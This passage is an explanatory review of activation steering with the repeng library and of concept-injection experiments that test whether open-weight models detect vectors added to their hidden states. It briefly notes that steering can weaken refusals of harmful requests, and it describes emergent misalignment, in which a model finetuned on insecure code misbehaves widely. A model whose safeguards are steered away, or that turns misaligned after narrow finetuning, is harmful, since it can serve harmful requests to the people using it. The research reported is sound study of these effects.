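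But the steered models were less coherent. One sarcastic answer about vaccines turned into a rant in capital letters with dozens of words joined by hyphens. When another language model compared pairs of answers, it judged the finetuned model more coherent than the steered one in 78% of cases for Llama, 94% for Qwen and 82% for Gemma. It preferred the finetuned model to the prompted one in 89%, 93% and 57% of cases. Steering and prompting were not compared directly, but these figures suggest that prompting is more coherent than steering on Gemma and perhaps not on Llama. Maiya and colleagues also used the first principal component, so a vector based on the mean might have done better.

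Steering wasn't easy to set up either. In the post, Vogel calls 2 a good middling coefficient. Maiya and colleagues needed coefficients of 0.7, 4 and 525 to get similar behaviour from their three models, and had to find them by trial and error. A likely reason for the wide range is that some models' hidden states contain much larger numbers than others', so the same coefficient has less effect on them.

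*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 130 papers and found that steering and related methods tend to control behaviour better than prompting or finetuning. Many papers in such a survey introduce their own steering method, which gives the researchers a reason to tune it more carefully than the prompts they compare it with. The survey also found that the methods need to become more reliable and to handle several concepts at once, long texts, and inputs unlike those used to make the vector better than they do now. Vogel's examples avoid the difficulties with several concepts and long texts because they use one vector at a time and are at most 128 tokens long.

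The idea of a dial has not held up well, because a negative coefficient does not always reverse the effect of a positive one. *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering* (2025) applied PCA-based control vectors to reasoning tasks. In Pythia-1.4B, a small research model, positive coefficients raised accuracy slightly. Negative coefficients had a much larger and more erratic effect on the model's probabilities, and seemed to push it towards one particular wrong answer.

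Control vectors that represent character traits are also called *persona vectors*. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) used them to audit open-weight models and found that training largely determines which traits steering can change. The models showed some traits without steering. Steering worked on others, but two of these could interfere when combined. For some traits the standard method found no usable direction, although a vector from a related finetuned model could work. The paper concludes that persona vectors are better thought of as a map of what training has done to a model than as a set of sliders. These findings largely undermine the claim that a vector can produce any behaviour at any strength.

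Even a vector that works can have side effects, because it pushes the model toward a trait whether or not the trait suits the situation. *EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes a model steered with a happiness vector that, when asked to comfort someone whose dog had died, called the loss "a very special and joyful occasion". Steering can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

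For someone running an open-weight model, it makes sense to try a prompt first, and a control vector is worth trying when the trait must persist through a long or hostile conversation. The hosts of the Practical AI podcast gave similar advice in *Representation Engineering (Activation Hacking)*, an episode largely about Vogel's post. They would start with a prompt and try control vectors before going to the expense of finetuning.

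### Who uses repeng

In February 2024 the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, in *Representation Engineering*, called the post's explanation "delightfully clear" and its examples "very convincing". One of the podcast's hosts found the post while looking up "activation hacking", a term that a guest from Nous Research had used. According to Ecosyste.ms' *repeng*, a page in an index of open-source software, the library's code went online on 21 January 2024. By December, 493 people had starred it on GitHub, the site that hosts it.

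repeng probably reached the most people through llama.cpp, thanks to the control-vector support that Vogel's earlier grant paid for. Someone can make a vector with repeng, save it as a file and load it in llama.cpp with a compressed copy of the model. By July 2024 a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face had published a collection of such files for creative writing, with separate controls for things like how descriptive or how gloomy a story is. The instructions warn people to lower the coefficients when they combine several vectors, which fits the interference that researchers later measured.

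llama.cpp no longer depends on repeng for this. Its own tool, llama.cpp's *cvector-generator*, makes control vectors with either PCA or the mean. In 2026 the developers of llama.cpp extended control-vector support to the models that still lacked it, including Qwen3.5.

Maiya and colleagues state that they ran Vogel's implementation in their research. EasySteer, a framework for fast model steering, also contains some of repeng's code, according to Vogel's proposal on Manifund. Vogel complains there that EasySteer is poorly documented and needs its own modified version of vLLM.

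EasySteer is much faster, though. Xu and colleagues tested both on the same graphics card with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. When generating many long answers at once, EasySteer produced 7,074 tokens per second and repeng 317, a 22-fold difference. When generating one long answer at a time, EasySteer produced 57 and repeng 35. The difference in speed matters to a company serving many users or a researcher who needs thousands of samples, but much less to a hobbyist running one conversation.

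Version 0.4.0 of repeng added support for sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into many simpler features. In the 2024 post, Vogel hoped that such features would give cleaner vectors and allow higher coefficients before the text became incoherent.

The most serious gap is in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. According to repeng's README, training vectors "currently does not work" with them, and the changelog up to version 0.4.0 lists no fix. Vogel thinks the problem can be solved "with some work". Many of the strongest open-weight models now use this design, so repeng's users are largely limited to other, often smaller models. EasySteer can steer mixture-of-experts models and also change the scores that determine which sub-networks a token goes through.

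repeng remains a common starting point. The README of Saklas, a newer steering tool listed on Ecosyste.ms, calls it "the well-known implementation in this space" and the one most people might reach for.

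## Can a small model detect a concept placed in its hidden states?

In October 2025, Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, published a way to test whether a model can notice a control vector added to its hidden states. In this method, which he named concept injection, a researcher adds the vector for a concept such as bread, tells the model that this may happen, and asks whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. The researcher knows which concept was added, so they can check the model's answer. Normally nobody can check a model's description of its own internal state, because the model may be repeating the kind of thing people write about their minds.

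According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' summary of Lindsey's results, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected about 20% of injections and did best when the injection came about two thirds of the way through the network. Lindsey called this a limited, functional kind of introspection and stressed that it is very unreliable. Introspection here means an accurate report of an internal state, caused by that state, so it does not require consciousness. Outsiders cannot edit Claude's hidden states, so Vogel tried to repeat the test on an open-weight model.

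### The December 2025 experiment

Vogel's post on vgel.me uses Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and two control vectors, "cat" and "bread". Vogel made them with repeng from pairs in which one prompt asks the model to talk about the concept and the other asks it to talk about anything. The test has four steps:

1. Vogel writes a first exchange. The user's message explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" and will do so in half the trials. The model's reply, which Vogel also writes, is just a pair of brackets.
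2. The program runs the model over this exchange with the vector added at layers 21 to 42, at a coefficient of 20, and stores the keys and values in the KV cache.
3. The program removes the vector.
4. A second message asks whether the model detects an injected thought in its previous message. The reply begins "The answer is", and the program reads the probability that "yes" comes next.

Vogel then compares this run with one on the same text without the vector. Because the text is identical, the model can't use it to tell whether the vector was applied. This test is stricter than steering the model while it answers, because an active vector can put the concept's name into the answer directly.

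The model's generated answer was that there was no injected thought, but injecting "cat" had raised the probability of "yes" from 0.150% to 0.522%. To strengthen the effect, Vogel added a document to the first message. It combined the abstract of Lindsey's paper with a summary of Janus's account of how information flows through a transformer.

Janus describes two routes for information. One runs up through the layers at a single token, and the other runs from earlier tokens to later ones through the stored keys and values. Information can take steps up and across in any order, so it can travel up *m* layers and across *n* tokens in C(*m* + *n*, *n*) ways. That makes 6 paths for two layers and two tokens, and more than 700 billion for 64 layers and ten tokens. Janus concludes that nothing in the architecture prevents a model from drawing on its earlier internal states. That is correct, but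 the number of paths is not evidence that a model uses any of them to describe itself.

With the document in the prompt, injecting "cat" raised "yes" to 53.1%, and injecting "bread" raised it to 20.2%. Vogel also tried a document of meaningless filler text of the same length, and a prompt that gave the wrong location for the injection:

| First message | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with "cat" | Odds of "yes" multiplied by |
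|---|---|---|---|
| Basic explanation | 0.150% | 0.522% | 3.5 |
| With the document | 0.757% | 53.1% | about 150 |
| With the document, wrong location | 3.3% | 22.3% | about 8 |
| With filler text | 0.020% | 4.2% | about 220 |

Vogel took the low figure for filler text as evidence that the document does more than make the prompt longer. The last column, which is not in the post, complicates this. The injection multiplied the odds of "yes" (its probability divided by the probability of any other answer) by more with filler than with the real document. The filler result is lower after the injection because it was much lower before it. The document's content may therefore make the model more likely to answer "yes" in general, while the extra length makes it more sensitive to the injection. Vogel mentions that a longer message gives more tokens to inject the concept over.

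The wrong-location result is harder to dismiss. It began with a coding mistake that made the prompt describe the concept as being only between the brackets. The prompt was otherwise nearly the same, but the multiplier fell from about 150 to about 8.

To check whether injection simply makes the model say "yes" more, Vogel asked 16 questions whose answer is obviously no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. With the document and "cat", the probability of "yes" rose roughly fivefold, from 0.001% to 0.005%. This is far smaller than the 150-fold rise but about the same as the rise with the basic explanation, so that first result would have been weak evidence by itself.

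Vogel later searched for the layers that gave the strongest response to "cat" and chose 18 to 33. With the document, "yes" then reached 89.5% for "cat" and 73.0% for "bread". The "bread" figure is fairer because Vogel did not choose the layers to suit that word. However, the model steered at those layers no longer talked about cats or bread when asked what it was thinking about, and Vogel had no firm explanation for this.

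### Where the signal appears and fades

Vogel used the logit lens to track the probability of "yes" across the network's layers. The injection stopped at layer 42, but "yes" did not begin to rise until about layer 46. An early rise, up to layer 52, appeared only with both a strong injection and the document. A later rise, which ended around layer 60 to 62, appeared in every run but was smaller without an injection. The probability of "yes" then fell sharply in the last two layers. Vogel imagines the model as a collection of circuits, some of which push towards "yes" only when there is an injection, while others push towards "no" whether or not there is one. This picture is useful, but the lens readings cannot show that such circuits exist.

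The model was much worse at naming the concept. Even when Vogel began its answer with a statement that it had detected a thought, leaving only the name to fill in, the lens gave "cat" a probability of at most about 0.5%.

The last experiment used emergent misalignment, in which finetuning a model on one narrow bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave much more widely. Vogel ran the first exchange through a misaligned finetune of Qwen, then switched back to the original model for the question. With the document, the probability of "yes" rose from 0.757% to 6.0%. A control vector made from the difference between the two models gave 5.3%. Vogel concluded that the model could detect the misaligned state but not describe it.

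Pearson-Vogel and colleagues no longer count this result as detection. In a larger test, they found that the vector raised "yes" by an average of 2.0 percentage points on questions about injection, but by 16.6 points on questions with no clear answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. For the switched model, the increases were 0.8 and 11.9 points.

### Nine concepts and 24 prompts

Vogel wrote *Latent Introspection* with Martin Vanek, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit, and they last revised it in November 2026. They submitted it to ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and a workshop version to ICLR, another conference. ICML's 2026 listing doesn't give a track for the paper, but it is probably a workshop paper.

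The paper keeps the 2025 protocol and adds concepts and prompts. The nine concepts are cats, bread, love, fear, death, truth, creativity, programming and music. Each prompt combines one of four descriptions of what the researcher does with one of six choices of background document. The descriptions are a correct one, a false one in which the researcher has finetuned the weights, a vague one, and a poetic one about echoes. The document choices are no document, the 2025 document, filler, a poetic text, cheerful writing about gardening, and a history of introspection in psychology.

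With the correct description, the 2025 document raised the probability of "yes" after an injection from 0.3% to 39.9%. False positives, where the model answers "yes" without an injection, rose by only 0.6 points. The paper combines these results by averaging the probabilities of a correct "yes" and a correct "no", so guessing scores 50%. With the document, the model scores about 70%, because it nearly always answers correctly when there is no injection but misses more than half of the injections.

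The vague version, which asks whether some concept seems particularly salient, did better than the correct description, scoring 68% to 84% compared with 42% to 70%. In a March 2026 LessWrong post, Vogel (as vgel), Vaněk and colleagues reported that the wrong description produced similar shifts to the correct one, so the model does not need to know how the injection works. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that talk of manipulating a model's internals may trigger a denial learned in training. They also concede that the vague question is easier, because an injected concept really is salient and the model could answer "yes" for that reason alone, without detecting the interference.

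The helpful document was not helpful everywhere. With the correct description, the three models in the paper scored:

| Model | No document | 2025 document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | about 50% | about 70% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |

In Llama, the document raised the false positive rate to 97%. In the larger Qwen model, any document helped, even filler, and the best score, 96.6%, came from pairing the wrong description with a poetic text. A researcher who tried only one prompt on one model could easily conclude that models detect injections well, or that they cannot detect them at all.

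### Which concept was it?

Because the model could not name concepts freely, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave it a numbered list of the nine, with an option for no injection, and shuffled the order between trials. The logit lens then gave the probability of each number at layer 62. The researchers measured success by mutual information, which is how much the prediction reduces uncertainty about the injected concept:

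*I* = *H*(prediction) − *H*(prediction given the concept)

Here *H* is uncertainty in bits. Predictions unrelated to the concept would score 0, and perfect ones would score log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. Adding the document to the correct description raised the score from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. The highest score, 1.66 bits, came from the prompt that combined the poetic description with the history of human introspection. All 24 prompts scored at least 0.52 bits.

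Success varied widely by concept. With the correct description and the 2025 document, the reading gave "programming" a probability of 99.7% when it was the injected concept, but also gave it a high probability for many other concepts, with an average of 43%. "Love" got 38.9% when injected, about eight times its average. "Cats" got 0.4% and "bread" 0.2%, so the reading practically never identified the two concepts from the original post. The team had picked the nine concepts partly because they did well at detection, so the results may not carry over to randomly chosen concepts.

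These figures also don't quite measure introspection in the ordinary sense. Most prompts did best at layer 62 of 64, and the information drops sharply in the last two layers, so the researchers could read the concept from the hidden states more easily than the model could report it.

### Is it only noise?

Sceptics have suggested that injection just makes a model less sure of its answers, so that a confident "no" drifts towards "yes" on any question. *Introspection or entropy?* (Sridharan, 2026) tested this on 14 open-weight models by comparing the question about injected thoughts with factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. On average, the logit of "yes" relative to "no" rose by practically the same amount for both, though individual models differed a lot in both directions. Sridharan also asked about one concept while injecting another, such as oceans and "masquerades", and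 the models were about as likely to say "yes" as when the concepts matched.

Sridharan makes a fair point that obvious questions are weak controls, because if "yes" starts near 0%, its logit can rise considerably while its probability hardly changes. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also included questions that tend to confuse the model, such as whether most spiders have six legs. With the correct description of the injection, the probability of "yes" on these questions moved by up to 25.8 points. With several documents, the shift was larger on these questions than on the question about injection, but not with the 2025 document, which moved the injection question's "yes" probability by 39.1 points.

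The paper's best evidence against the uncertainty explanation is a control that replaces each concept vector with a random one of the same size. Over 16 prompts, random vectors raised "yes" by 0.24 points on average and concept vectors raised it by 21.1, so the effect depends on what the vector represents. The layer search in the 2025 post also counts against this explanation. If the model were only losing confidence, "yes" should end up near 50%, but it went to 89.5% and 73.0% while answers to the control questions did not change.

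Noise and introspection are hard to separate in small models, so Victor Godet, one of the paper's early reviewers, used a different test in *Introspection via localization* (2025). The model has to identify where in the prompt the injection occurred, so a general tendency to say "yes" doesn't help. In one version, Gemma 3 27B chose the right sentence out of five in 98% of trials, compared with 20% for guessing. This is stronger evidence that information about an injection reaches the model's output than a yes-or-no answer would be.

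### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) accept that models can detect injections but doubt that they know what has been injected. They tested 821 concepts on two much larger open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Among trials with coherent answers, Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9%, depending on the layer, and named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Neither model gave a false positive.

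About three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", whatever the injected concept. If the model had partial access to the concept, one would expect related guesses, such as "river" for "ocean". When Lederman and Mahowald stopped steering before the answer, Qwen detected about as many injections but mentioned the right concept much less often at middle and late layers. They conclude that the model detects a disturbance, and that continued steering then pushes the concept's name into the answer.

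The controls also show that a steered model can agree with absurd claims. At one of the layers where detection worked well, Qwen answered "yes" 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands. It also answered "yes" in 16.3% of coherent trials when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Its "yes" rate for real injections was higher than both, so the effect remained, but a good part of any "yes" rate may come from the style of the question.

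The list test in *Latent Introspection* seems to contradict Lederman and Mahowald, since a model needs some information about the concept to pick it from a list. They answer that the concept's trace may persist in the KV cache without the model recognising it as an injected thought. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues argue that their result rules out a mere preference for concept words, because the vector is off when the model answers and the answer is a number from a shuffled list. But they accept that a general anomaly signal plus a persisting trace could explain everything they found. In Qwen-32B, prompts that made the model say "yes" more after an injection also tended to yield more information about the concept (a correlation of 0.68). This is only weak evidence that one ability underlies both, because the two larger models showed no significant correlation.

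Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that behaviour alone cannot establish introspection in a strong sense and that researchers must rule out pattern matching on surface cues. In their experiments, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report them, models that seemed to detect injections could not reliably tell a change to their hidden states from a matching change to the text. That would suggest the models have only a general sense that something is odd. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that changing the text also changes the hidden states, so a model might detect the change and still mistake its source. They have not run this test and do not claim that the model monitors its own states as such. Singh and colleagues also failed to reproduce detection in Qwen2.5-72B. The prompt is the likely reason, since that model scored 55% without a document and 79% to 94% with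 one.

Another attempt, on Llama 3.1 405B, had no successes in 400 trials. It used Lindsey's full criterion, which requires the model to notice the injection, name the concept immediately and stay coherent. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues do not discuss this result, but their measure is far more lenient, so both findings can be true. The attempt also covered only two concepts and used compressed weights. It injected at layers 70 to 100 and may have missed the layers that work, since Lederman and Mahowald found the most detection in the same model at layer 30 (31.7%) and the least at layer 70 (4.3%).

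### Why the answer is usually no

Lederman and Mahowald did confirm one of Vogel's more surprising findings. When their models denied an injection that had taken place, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in trials without an injection, and then fell in the late layers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest three possible causes of this drop. Training a model to be a good assistant may discourage it from making odd claims about itself, its original training text may contain few such claims, or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model defaults to "no".

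*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a circuit that could explain the denial. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues describe two stages in Gemma 3 27B. Later "gate" features produce "no" by default. When a concept is injected, earlier "evidence carrier" features respond and suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "yes". The paper provides causal evidence, which the lens readings could not. Removing the direction associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%.

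Macar and colleagues also found that the ability comes from post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Post-training therefore seems both to create the ability and to hide much of it. Lindsey co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent check on the original study. Nobody has shown that the same circuit operates in Qwen-32B.

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, 2026) reports that small models can learn to detect injected concepts through direct training. In earlier work by Rivera and Africa, which vgel and colleagues summarise, the best finetuned model detected 95.5% of injections of concepts it had not seen in training and identified the concept in 71.2%. Oddly, models that had learned to detect steering also became easier to steer.
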